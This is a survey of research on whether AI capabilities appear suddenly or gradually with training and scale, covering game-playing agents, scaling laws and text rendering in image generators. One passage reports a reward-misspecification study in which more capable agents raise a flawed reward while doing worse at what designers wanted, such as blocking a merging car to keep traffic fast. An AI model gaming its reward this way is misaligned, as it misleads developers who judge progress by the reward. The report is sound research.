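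In 12 of the probe's largest errors on Stockfish's total evaluation, the probe rated White's position much more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because the program's search deals with them. AlphaZero's network has to account for some of them itself, so these errors reflect a difference between the two programs, not a gap in what the network had learned.

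Testing behaviour directly avoids some of these difficulties. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, did this for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to build an unbroken chain between two opposite sides of the board. They examined AlphaZero-style programs trained by another researcher. They looked for nine patterns, including the bridge, a pair of pieces that the opponent cannot separate because there are two ways of joining them. For seven of the patterns, they set up boards on which the program would win if it used the pattern and lose if it did not. They tested the search and the network's policy separately, and also trained probes.

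The programs began to do better on these boards about halfway through training. The search improved first, then the policy, and probe scores generally rose later than success on the boards. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers a concept and the network then learns it by imitating the search. Before the success rate improved, the program's ratings of the correct moves were already catching up with its ratings of the alternatives. The success rate did not reflect this progress until the correct move was rated highest.

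The order in which behaviour and probes improved is less certain than the order for search and policy. The researchers dated the start of learning to a 5% improvement over the starting level, and a probe may need more learning than a behavioural test to show that improvement. But if chess is like Hex, dates taken from the network alone are too late for AlphaZero as a whole. The opening probabilities in chess come from the network without its search, so the complete program may have been choosing good first moves somewhat earlier.

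The Hex results also give little support to the idea that networks learn simple concepts before complex ones. The patterns developed in parallel with each other and with the network's representation of which cells are adjacent, which one might have expected to come first.

The chess and Hex studies did not test whether changing a concept inside the network would change how it played. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The agent has no search procedure or explicit model of the game, only a network that repeats its computation three times before each move. Probes could read from the network's activations where the agent would walk next and which way it would push each box.

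The researchers then built puzzles with a short solution and a long one. They altered the agent's activations to represent "never" along the short route and the direction that led onto the long one. Doing this for the agent's own path made it take the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer. Doing it for a box's path worked in 56% to 81% of trials, while random changes of similar size worked in 4% to 34%. The agent was therefore using the plans that the probes had found.

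Bush and colleagues studied when this planning developed by testing a checkpoint after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of a 250-million-move run. At each checkpoint, they made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a puzzle, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. At checkpoints where the probes could read the agent's plans more accurately, the extra computation helped it solve more additional puzzles. The agent's plans and its ability to use extra computation developed together, perhaps because it had no separate search to do the planning before its network could. The main comparison plots the two against each other, not against training time, so it does not show how quickly either rose.

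### Late and missing concepts

A program can become very strong without learning every concept that human players consider basic. In Go, a ladder is a chase across the board in which one player threatens to capture the other's stones at every move. Lovering and colleagues cite an analysis of ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero that only partly mastered ladders. Similarly, their own Hex program still played in useless cells in about 25% of the relevant tests at the end of training. AlphaZero's loss function rewards winning but not winning quickly, so the program isn't penalized for wasting a move when the game is already won.

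AlphaZero was also still learning new things about chess late in its training. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues compared two late versions only 75 Elo points apart and kept the positions in which the two versions preferred different moves. In these positions, they looked for patterns of activation that distinguished the line of play AlphaZero chose from the inferior lines it had considered. They discarded 97.6% of these candidate concepts for failing a test of whether a weaker version of the network could learn them from examples. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for them too well.

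Four chess grandmasters tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Each grandmaster saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in all, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study had no comparison group, so easier final puzzles or practice alone may explain part of the gain. Even so, the results suggest that AlphaZero was still learning ideas new to some of the best human players long after it had learned the value of a rook.

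Schut and colleagues chose these concepts because AlphaZero learned them late in training, and did not measure how quickly each one formed. Their teaching test shows that the pace of learning depends heavily on the examples. The weaker network trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training examples) on a small set of positions that illustrated one concept. The researchers estimated that self-play would have needed 10,000 to 100,000 epochs to reach the same level. Random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. As with the waits in hide-and-seek, AlphaZero may have learned some concepts late because self-play seldom produced positions that taught them.

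## Do other game agents show the same jumps?

Agents that play capture the flag, simulated football and the video game Dota 2 also learned some skills quickly, but other skills took weeks. Overall ratings in football and Dota 2 climbed fast at first and more slowly later. Among finished networks, playing strength in board games follows simple curves as training effort grows, but success at a hard maze can jump from one network size to the next.

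### Capture the flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play capture the flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to pick up the flag in the other team's base and carry it home. Tagging an opponent sends that opponent back to their base, and the team with the most captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and the points they scored, and every game took place on a newly generated map.

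The researchers trained 30 agents at once, which played with and against each other. Winning is too rare a signal to learn much from, and simpler agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. So each of the 30 had its own internal reward, with a separate weight for each of 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag. During training, altered copies of the stronger agents replaced the weaker ones, so these weights evolved along with the play. The agents' Elo ratings eventually rose well above those of strong human players. Two professional game testers practised against a fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only a quarter of their games.

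Jaderberg and colleagues used software to sort short stretches of the agents' play into 32 types of behaviour, and plotted how often three of them occurred over 450,000 games. The agents learned early to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly vanished. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end.

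The agents may well have kept the ability to follow teammates and stopped using it because other behaviour earned more reward, though a graph of teammate following would look like an ability gained and then lost. The rewards also changed during training. The agents put a large weight on picking up the flag early on, but that weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team score both doubled. Jaderberg and colleagues link the return of home defence to the larger penalty. A change in behaviour can therefore reflect a change in the reward as well as a new skill. Hide-and-seek did not have this complication because its reward rule stayed the same.

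The researchers also used probes to test whether the network represented 200 yes-or-no facts about the game. The network learned about its own base first, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and only later about tagging and its teammate's situation. Again, the date at which a concept appeared depended on how it was measured. After 45,000 games, a probe on the whole network could detect whether a teammate held the flag, using information spread over many neurons. A single neuron that responded to this fact appeared only at around 200,000 games.

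### Humanoid football

In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), Liu, Lever and colleagues gave their agents a harder body to control, a simulated human figure with 56 separately controlled joint movements. The agents played 45-second matches in teams of two. A network had already learned to imitate recordings of human movement, and other agents had practised four drills (following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target). What these agents learned guided the players' early training. The players then trained against each other in populations of 16 for 80 billion time steps, or about six weeks. The researchers ran the experiment three times.

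The players quickly learned to control their bodies. After six hours, less than 1% of the training time, they recovered from 80% of their falls. By 24 hours, or 1.5 billion steps, they had nearly perfected getting up, and they ran much faster and held the ball more.

Teamwork got worse at first. Division of labour was measured as the share of time that exactly one member of a team was within two metres of the ball. It fell during the first day because both players had learned to run to the ball and crowded around it. It began to rise after about 1.5 billion steps and was above 0.85 by the end of training. One player would go for the ball while the other often ran up the pitch, ready for a pass.

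Liu and colleagues describe this as a transition between two phases. It was a turning point in the statistic but not necessarily a jump, since the first phase took about 2% of the training steps and the second took the rest. Some of the teamwork developed slowly. To test passing, the researchers set up five-second games in which one attacker had the ball deep in its own half and its teammate was on one wing. Early in training, the attacker kicked towards the teammate's side less than half the time. After six weeks, it did so 60% of the time.

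The players' choices also came to depend more on the other players. To measure this, the researchers moved the ball or another player to a random place on the pitch and calculated how much the player's policy changed. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate, and 700 times as much as moving an opponent. By the end of training, moving the ball had less than 5 times the effect of moving the teammate and 10 times that of moving an opponent.

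Liu and colleagues rated the players by Elo in matches against 13 fixed opponents that were not part of the training. After about two weeks, the best player decisively beat all 13. The rating then kept rising, but more slowly. The published curve uses the top three players from each population of 16, so it may not show a sudden gain or collapse in any of the others.

Other versions of the experiment show that the quick early progress depended heavily on the preparation. When players had the drills but were rewarded only for goals, they learned to score but could not get up after a fall. Without the drills, the players in two of three runs crossed the pitch by rolling on the ground. In the third they ran, but moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands. A skill that took six hours to learn under one training scheme did not appear at all under another, so the time it took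 is weak evidence of how hard the skill is in general.

### Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and an agent makes about 20,000 decisions in that time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019 after ten months of development. The researchers then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the game and the software. After two months, Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

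The researchers used the TrueSkill rating system, in which an agent that acts at random has a rating of 0 and an agent rated about 8.3 points above its opponent wins 80% of games. They give Rerun's rating on five days.

| Day of training | Rating | Average gain per day since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 13 | 210 | 16.2 |
| 20 | 232 | 3.1 |
| 33 | 245 | 1.0 |
| 42 | 258 | 1.4 |

Rerun made four-fifths of this progress in less than a third of the time. The small recovery after day 33 followed a cut in the bonus that encouraged the agent to vary its actions. We can't tell whether the cut caused the recovery without a run that kept the old bonus.

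Berner and colleagues suspect that the fast start comes from the rating scale, because it is easier to learn to beat a bad player consistently than a good one. A rating of 210 corresponds to a chain of about 25 players in which each beats the one before in 80% of games. An agent near the bottom of the chain may move up one place by learning not to walk into enemy fire, while an agent near the top has to improve on play that is already excellent.

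The same progress would look much more abrupt if measured only by wins against a strong opponent. Suppose a human team has a rating of 250, and Rerun's rating changed linearly between the days in the table. Rerun would have won almost no games against this team for the first three weeks. Its share of wins would then have risen from 20% to 80% between about day 30 and day 42, while its rating climbed by little more than a point a day.

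OpenAI Five's rating began to rise faster after about 600 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second). Berner and colleagues attribute part of this to how they tested the agent. They rated every version of it on the final version of the game. Around the time the rise sped up, they had moved to a major new version of the game and let the agent control buyback, which brings a dead hero back into play. Agents from before these changes were tested on a game they had not learned, so their ratings were too low.

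OpenAI Five's developers also kept the curve smooth. They changed the game or the network more than twenty times during training, using methods that let the agent keep its skill. When they first gave the agents control of buyback all at once, the agents used it badly, began to adapt their whole strategy to games full of such mistakes, and played much worse. The developers then gave them control in a slowly growing share of games. If the rating fell, they went back and tried again more slowly. Without this supervision, the curve might have been more uneven.

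In Dota 2, agents struggled to learn one particular skill, killing Roshan, a powerful monster that waits at a fixed place on the map. Early agents were too weak to kill it, and by the time they were strong enough, they had learned never to go near it. The researchers gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, from none to the full amount, so that even weak agents could sometimes kill it.

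The other episode involved an item called Divine Rapier. As Rerun's agents began to buy it, their reward and rating both fell. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the item, the rating kept rising. The original agent had shown no such drop, which Berner and colleagues think is because they had added the item only after the five heroes had begun to share their rewards fully. A newly acquired behaviour can therefore make an agent weaker, and its effect can depend on what the agent has already learned.

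Most of the broader changes in OpenAI Five's play seem to have been gradual. It first relied on big group fights, and either won in under 20 minutes or lost a long game. Later it learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind. Rerun's forecasts of who would win a game were already informative at version 5,000 and kept improving up to version 56,000.

### Smooth laws for playing strength

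Several researchers have compared the final strength of agents trained with different amounts of computation. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style agents on Hex boards of different sizes. On each board, the Elo rating rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of computation, then levelled off close to perfect play. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) also found a regular pattern: playing strength in the board games Connect Four and Pentago followed a power law in the number of parameters and in computation.

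These two descriptions agree. Let a player's strength be

strength = 10^(Elo/400)

so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. If strength is proportional to C^a, where C is the computation used in training and a is a constant, then

Elo = 400 × a × log₁₀(C) + constant

With a = 0.5, every tenfold increase in computation adds 200 Elo points, which gives the larger agent an expected score of about 0.76 against the smaller one. Someone who has trained a few small agents can fit a line to their ratings and extend it to estimate the strength of a larger one.

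As with hide-and-seek, though, a higher rating would not show whether the agent had found a new tactic or improved an old one.

### Measuring a score by what it costs

In many tasks, the agent has no opponent and collects points. Points are a poor measure of steady progress because their value depends on the rules. If a maze gives 100 points at the exit and none before it, the agent's score will rise steeply even if it gets a little better at finding its way every day.

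Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) dealt with this in *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the raw score with "intrinsic performance", the least computation that any network in a family of different sizes needs to reach the same score. They found that intrinsic performance followed power laws in network size and amount of experience, even though raw scores need not rise smoothly.

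Suppose the best networks trained with 10, 20, 40 and 80 units of computation score 1, 2, 4 and 70 points. The raw score jumps at the last step, but intrinsic performance doubles each time, from 10 to 20, 40 and 80. This result is guaranteed for the most efficient networks, because the measure defines their performance as the computation they used. The power laws are informative about the other networks, such as one too small for the amount of training it gets.

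Rerun's ratings can illustrate the change of scale if days of training stand in for computation. Rerun took 13 days to reach 210 points and another 29 days to gain the next 48. Measured in days of training, the later progress is more than twice as large as the early burst.

Researchers can use Hilton and colleagues' measure, intrinsic performance, to check whether training is working as expected. It doesn't help predict when an agent will get out of the maze, because that requires converting intrinsic performance back into points, where the rise is still steep. It also can't detect progress while the score stays at exactly zero.

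Berner and colleagues used a similar idea to compare training settings for Dota 2:

speedup at rating T = updates the standard run needs to reach T ÷ updates the new run needs to reach T

With batches eight times larger, the system reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times faster. Within the range tested, smaller batches only slowed learning, whereas in hide-and-seek the smallest ones seemed to prevent the later tactics altogether. When the system used each piece of game data two or three times instead of once, learning took about twice as long. When it used each piece around six times, its rating seems to have levelled off below 75. The run never reached higher ratings, so no speedup can be calculated for them.

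### Networks with up to 1,024 layers

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found abrupt gains with scale in agents trained to reach goals. Most networks for this kind of reinforcement learning have two to five layers, or stages of computation. Wang and colleagues compared networks of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers on ten tasks, and went up to 1,024 layers on one of the hardest.

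In each task, a simulated robot arm, four-legged "ant" or humanoid has to get to a goal or move an object to it. The agent learns from its own attempts, without human examples to copy. A critic network learns to distinguish goals that the agent later reached in the same attempt from goals taken from other attempts. A second network, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic rates as leading to the goal. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near the goal.

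| Task | Score with 4 layers | Score with 64 layers | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Binpick Hard | 38 | 219 | 5.7 times |
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 | 2.5 times |
| Arm Push Hard | 171 | 410 | 2.4 times |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25 times |
| Ant U5-Maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63 times |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 times |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 times |
| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 | 52 times |
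| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 times |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 times |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 2 to 50 times, which excludes the smallest and largest improvements. The multiples are a bad measure of how much an agent improved. Humanoid Big Maze has by far the largest multiple but the smallest gain in time spent near the goal, 59 steps out of 1,000. Arm Push Easy gained 454 steps but improved only 2.5 times, because the small network could already do much of the task.

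Wang and colleagues report that performance often jumped at a critical network depth instead of rising gradually, at 8 layers for Ant Big Maze and 64 for Humanoid U-Maze. On the basic Humanoid task, the agent with 4 layers fell over or threw itself towards the goal, while the agent with 16 layers walked upright. In Humanoid U-Maze, a wall stands between the agent and the goal. With 64 layers the agent still struggled and collapsed on the ground, but with 256 it learned to vault the wall, or to sit on it and wriggle across. On this task, the score therefore jumped at a smaller depth than the one at which the agent learned to cross the wall.

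The evidence for jumps is weaker on tasks where the small network already did fairly well. Arm Push Easy, Arm Push Hard and Ant Hardest Maze improved by 1.8 to 2.5 times over four doublings of depth, which a gradual rise could easily produce. Results were also graded in an experiment where agents trained only on goals up to 3 units away and were tested on goals up to 6 units away, around a wall. Agents with 4 layers reached only the nearest of the test goals, those with 16 had moderate success, and those with 64 sometimes reached the farthest goal.

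The gaps between the tested network sizes limit what we can conclude about the jumps. Layers come in blocks of four, so no size falls between 4 and 8 layers, where the score on Ant Big Maze jumped. But the main comparison skips seven possible sizes between 32 and 64 layers, and the score on Humanoid U-Maze may have climbed steadily across them.

Depth matters in mazes, possibly because a deeper critic can learn the route around walls. In one maze, the ant has to start by moving away from the goal. The critic with 4 layers rated places by their straight-line distance from the goal, ignoring the wall between them, while the critic with 64 layers gave high ratings along the actual route. An agent guided by the shallow critic presses up against the wall, and a slightly more accurate estimate of distance would not get it past.

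A second experiment separated the ability to learn from the ability to explore. One network, the collector, gathered all the data, and a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. A deeper network therefore seems both to find more useful experience and to learn more from it. Together, these effects could turn a modest advantage into a large one over a training run.

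Adding layers helped only under some conditions. Three established algorithms did no better, or did worse, with more than 4 layers. When Wang and colleagues' own method learned from a fixed set of recorded data, 64 layers made performance much worse on two of three tasks. The gains also shrank or disappeared without certain design features that keep the numbers inside a deep network stable. A network with 8 narrow layers beat one with 4 layers that were eight times as wide on all three tasks tested, although the wide network had many times more parameters. The critical depths depend on the combination of task, algorithm and network design, so a researcher could not have predicted them from size alone.

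The jumps on the two humanoid mazes were not jumps in the state of the art either, because an older algorithm called SAC, with a network of ordinary size, did at least as well there as the new method with 64 layers. SAC also trained in 3 hours instead of 47 on Humanoid U-Maze. The new method's scores multiplied by 50 and by 1,051 as its network grew, but the best available agent hardly improved. On the other eight tasks, the deep networks beat all the older methods.

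### When a stronger agent behaves worse

A jump with scale can also make an agent worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave agents a reward that only roughly matched what the designers wanted. They varied the agents' capability, for example by using a larger network or training for longer. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but did worse at what the designers wanted, and in some cases their behaviour shifted abruptly at a certain level of capability.

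One of their simulations has cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The designers want short journeys for everyone, but the reward is the average speed of the traffic. Agents with small networks let the car they control merge, but agents with larger networks learned to stop it on the slip road, which keeps the motorway traffic fast but leaves that car stuck. This raised the reward, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen an improvement.

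Across these studies, progress looks smooth on measures that combine many abilities or rescale progress by the compute it takes, such as Elo, TrueSkill and intrinsic performance. Jumps appear in measures that depend on one obstacle or one choice, such as whether an agent gets past a wall or lets a car merge. The division is not strict, since passing in football improved slowly and a rule change bent the Dota 2 rating curve. But it means that a developer can forecast well how strong the next agent will be and still not know what it will do.

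## Did image generators learn to write only at large scale?

Google's text-to-image model Parti came in four sizes, and in the examples its developers published in 2022, only the largest wrote short signs accurately. These examples are too few to show how sudden the improvement was. A later experiment found that size was not the only obstacle, because generators trained in the same way spelled far better when they had access to the individual letters of the prompt. By 2026, some models smaller than the largest Parti could write much longer texts.

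### Four sizes of Parti

Yu and colleagues trained versions of Parti with 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. All four learned from the same mixture of captioned pictures and used the same image tokenizer. Each model produced 16 pictures per prompt, and a separate network ranked them by how well they matched the prompt. The researchers printed the top-ranked picture from each model side by side.

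Two of the prompts in this comparison asked for writing. One described a kangaroo in front of the Sydney Opera House with a sign on its chest that says "Welcome Friends!". The other described a green sign at the edge of the Grand Canyon with the words "Very Deep Learning". Yu and colleagues report that the 20-billion-parameter model wrote both texts precisely, compared with the 3-billion-parameter model. They did not hand-pick the best pictures, but they chose the prompts, and the comparison of writing uses only eight pictures.

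Printing only the top picture of 16 can also exaggerate the difference between two models. If the ranking network always ranked a correctly written sign first when there was one, a model that gets the text right in 1% of its pictures would have a correct sign printed 15% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.15). A model that gets it right in 20% would have one printed 97% of the time. The real ranking network probably missed some spelling mistakes, which would make this effect smaller.

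Even the largest model could not write reliably. Yu and colleagues call its text "hit-or-miss" and report that it often got a few characters wrong even on simple prompts and made more errors in complicated scenes. When they asked for a robot painted on a brick wall with the words "Fly an airplane", it garbled or left out some of the words, and in one picture it also drew an airplane.

### Image quality and human preferences

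Broader measures of Parti's image quality improved with each increase in model size. The most common one, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares generated pictures with real photographs. An image-recognition network extracts features from both sets, and the FID is the distance between the statistics of those features, so a lower score is better.

| Parameters | Increase in size | FID | Fall in FID per doubling of size |
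|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | | 14.10 | |
| 750 million | 2.1 times | 10.71 | 3.1 |
| 3 billion | 4 times | 8.10 | 1.3 |
| 20 billion | 6.7 times | 7.23 | 0.3 |

Yu and colleagues describe the step from 750 million to 3 billion parameters as a significant jump in quality, and mention text as one of the harder tasks on which the 20-billion-parameter model then did better. So writing improved on the step where general quality, as measured by FID, improved least. Both can be true because the captions used for the FID describe everyday scenes, such as a bowl of broccoli and apples, so a model could get a very good score without being able to spell.

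The last step, from 3 billion to 20 billion parameters, is also the widest. Nobody trained a Parti with 7 or 10 billion parameters, and such a model might have written "Welcome Friends!" with one letter wrong, or correctly in a third of its pictures. Size also may not have been the only difference between the two models. The 20-billion model's text encoder, the part that processes the prompt, had some training on ordinary web text before any training with pictures. The researchers made this the default for the larger model after finding that it helped the 3-billion one slightly.

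Human raters saw a moderate difference between the two largest models. On about 1,600 prompts, with five people judging each pair of pictures, a majority thought the 20-billion-parameter model's picture matched the prompt better in 62.7% of cases and looked more realistic in 56.8%. Raters judged the match on everything in the prompt, including objects, colours and positions, and most prompts asked for no writing. The larger model's advantage was especially clear on prompts with writing and symbols, which fits the two published examples. But these preferences don't measure how much of the text was correct, because a rater would choose "Welcme Friends!" over "Wlcom Frensd!" although both are wrong.

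### One wrong letter spoils the sign

People tend to judge a sign as right or wrong as a whole. Full-string accuracy does the same by counting the share of pictures in which the entire text is correct. If a model gets each character right with probability c, independently of the others, then for a text of n characters

full-string accuracy = cⁿ

"Welcome Friends!" has 15 characters without the space.

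| Characters correct | 15-character text fully correct | 100-character text fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | Almost never |
| 90% | 21% | Almost never |
| 95% | 46% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 86% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If four models had the first four character accuracies in this table, the smallest would almost always fail to write the sign and the largest would usually succeed, although the smallest already got four letters in five right. The apparent threshold also depends on the length of the text. A model with 99% character accuracy writes most short signs correctly but gets most 100-character notices wrong. (A later section takes up the general effect of all-or-nothing measures.)

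Errors need not be independent. If a model wrote nine signs in ten perfectly and the tenth as complete gibberish, its character accuracy and full-string accuracy would both be 90%, whereas independent errors would put full-string accuracy at 21%. Recent tests suggest that errors are often scattered across enough words for the choice of measure to matter. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) found that one model got relatively few characters wrong but a larger share of words. *WeLM-Image* (2026) gives scores for two other recent models, GLM-Image and Qwen-Image. GLM-Image leads by 0.943 to 0.915 on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, and by almost twice as much, 0.886 to 0.834, on whole words.

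The pictures that Yu and colleagues published are therefore consistent with a gradual improvement in Parti's lettering. We can't tell whether it did improve gradually, because their comparison of the four model sizes doesn't include a count of correct letters.

### Why tokens hide spelling

Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022), in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, examined the text encoder as a possible cause of the misspellings. Most text encoders of the time split a prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "stomach" usually has its own token, which the encoder receives as a number. The encoder uses that number to look up a list of learned values, and nothing in this process reveals that the word starts with an s. Liu and colleagues call such encoders character-blind. Parti, Imagen, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion all used them.

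A character-blind network can learn spelling only indirectly. Liu and colleagues suggest that web pages with pronunciation guides, alphabetical lists or typing errors might contain enough clues, though they did not trace where the knowledge comes from. To measure how much the networks had learned, they made a text-only test called WikiSpell, in which a model has to write out a word letter by letter, with no partial credit.

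| Model | Input | Most common 1% of words spelled correctly | Rarest 50% of words spelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Base | Tokens | 14% | 29% |
| T5 Large | Tokens | 12% | 22% |
| T5 XL | Tokens | 50% | 64% |
| T5 XXL | Tokens | 66% | 65% |
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | Tokens | 84% | 69% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | Tokens | 99% | 97% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | Tokens | 100% | 99% |
| ByT5 Base | Bytes | 97% | 97% |
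| ByT5 XXL | Bytes | 98% | 98% |

The smaller T5 models spelled common words less accurately than rare ones. In T5's vocabulary, 87% of the most common words are single tokens, while rare words are split into several tokens, which give more clues to the spelling.

Among the T5 models, accuracy in spelling common words rises from 12% to 50% from one model size to the next. An image generator that switched to the larger encoder might therefore have started to spell quite suddenly. The PaLM results don't belong on the same curve, because PaLM was given 20 examples in its prompt, whereas the T5 models had extra training on spelling. Liu and colleagues conclude that character-blind models need more than 100 billion parameters to spell almost perfectly. Their figures for English are a little more favourable, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM already spelled 97% to 99% of words correctly. In Thai,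 even the largest PaLM spelled only 63% correctly.

ByT5 is a version of T5 that reads text as bytes instead of tokens. In English text, each letter is one byte. The smallest version tested had 300 million parameters and spelled 97% of both common and rare words correctly. Networks had needed to be enormous to spell well because they were given tokens.

### Better spelling with the same training

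Spelling a word is only part of drawing it, so Liu and colleagues then trained five image-generating diffusion models that differed only in the text encoder. Two used T5, two used ByT5, and one combined T5 with a small ByT5. Each was trained for 500,000 steps on the same 400 million captioned pictures. Each model then drew four pictures for each of 500 prompts, which asked for a sign with a given word written on it. Optical character recognition (OCR) software read the signs, and a picture counted as correct only if the whole word was right.

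The generators with character-level encoders scored more than 25 percentage points higher than the T5 ones on the most common words and more than 30 points higher on the rarest. Neither a bigger encoder nor longer training closed the gap. The generator with the smaller ByT5 encoder, at 2.6 billion parameters, spelled much better than the one with the larger T5 encoder, at 4.6 billion. A version of Imagen with the same large T5 encoder, trained for more than six times as many steps, was still at least 15 points behind on common words.

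The OCR software probably made the gap look smaller than it was. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, 34% of the outputs counted as errors for a ByT5 model were actually correct, compared with 9% for a T5 model.

The T5 generators' mistakes also suggest that they lacked knowledge of spelling. They wrote "fighted" for "fought", and added a wrong "-ed" in 11% of pictures of irregular past-tense verbs, which the ByT5 generators never did. On at least 10% of the most common words, the T5 generators got all four pictures wrong. This never happened with the ByT5 generators, whose remaining errors varied from one picture of a word to the next. The T5 generators' repeated failures on the same words also mean that their errors were not independent, although the simple formula for full-string accuracy assumes that errors are.

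The encoders also differed in their training data, since ByT5 had learned from over 100 languages and T5 mainly from English. The researchers could not afford to train new encoders that differed only in their input. ByT5 had seen about 70 times less English than T5, which would normally be a disadvantage on English words, so access to letters is the most likely explanation for its better spelling. However, raters thought the pictures from T5 matched general prompts better in 60% of cases. The combined encoder removed most of ByT5's disadvantage on general prompts, even though adding the small ByT5 made the encoder only 4.8% bigger.

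These results don't transfer directly to Parti, because Liu and colleagues kept their text encoders fixed while training the rest of the generator, whereas Parti's encoder continued to learn. But Parti also read tokens instead of letters, so its largest version may have written better partly because it had learned spellings that a smaller model could have got from letters.

### Learning where the letters go

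Even with access to individual letters, the ByT5 generators dropped, repeated or merged them, and all five models struggled with longer texts. Liu and colleagues attribute these errors to the part of the generator that draws the picture, which has to shape each letter and put it in the right place.

Developers have since worked on both spelling and layout. *UltraText Bench* (2026) reviews several of their methods. GlyphControl, from 2023, gives the generator a picture of the letters, so it only has to work them into the scene. TextDiffuser first predicts where each character should go, and its successor uses a language model to plan the words and their positions. Glyph-ByT5, from 2024, reads the prompt as bytes. TextCrafter adds a training reward based on what OCR software can read in the finished picture.

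Training data also matters. Parti's developers did not select any pictures specifically to teach it to write, but many ordinary captioned pictures contain text. Liu and colleagues looked at 100 random pictures from their own training set, which was also part of Parti's training data. About 71 contained writing, and in about 60 some of that writing matched the caption. Later developers have collected millions of pictures chosen for the text in them.

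*Imagine Before You Draw* (2026) separates the effect of planning from that of data. It trained two versions of Show-o2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that generates both text and images, on the same 6.35 million pictures of English text, using almost the same amount of computation. One version drew the picture directly. The other first produced a short sequence of tokens describing the picture's content and layout, then used this plan to guide the drawing. OCR software measured how much of the requested text each version drew correctly on three sets of prompts.

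| Test set | Accuracy without a plan | Accuracy with a plan | Character error rate without a plan | Character error rate with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextScenesHQ | 2.6% | 16.3% | 88% | 77% |
| TextVisionBlend | 76.5% | 80.1% | 22% | 20% |
| StyleTextSynth | 21.8% | 32.9% | 59% | 60% |

On TextScenesHQ, accuracy rose sixfold, and the small model came close to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 8.1 billion parameters and scored 19.0%, but the character error rate fell only from 88% to 77%. On StyleTextSynth, accuracy rose by half while the character error rate got slightly worse. The plan's effect therefore looks much larger in the accuracy figures than in the character error rates.

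The choice of test set affected the score more than the plan did. Without a plan, the same network looked almost unable to write on TextScenesHQ but competent on TextVisionBlend. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 69% on TextScenesHQ and 8% on TextVisionBlend. Some of Show-o2's training pictures came from the same collection as these tests, which may have helped it on the kinds of picture common there. A single score from tests like these therefore can't establish the size at which a model learns to write.

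Planning with a language model can also reduce the number of parameters needed. *Planning and Rendering in Concert* (2026) describes DuetGen, which pairs a language model that lays out the text with a diffusion model that draws it. On CVTG-2K, a test with several pieces of text in each picture, DuetGen got 82.9% of words right. Alibaba's Qwen-Image, which has 20 billion parameters and was trained on more data, got 83.0%.

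### Small models and leading systems in 2026

The Decoder (2026) reports that Alibaba's next major version, Qwen-Image-2.0, released in February 2026, has 7 billion parameters instead of 20 billion and can also edit pictures. In one of Alibaba's demonstrations, the model wrote nearly all of a classical Chinese preface with only a few wrong characters. The developers chose these demonstrations, as Parti's developers chose their prompts.

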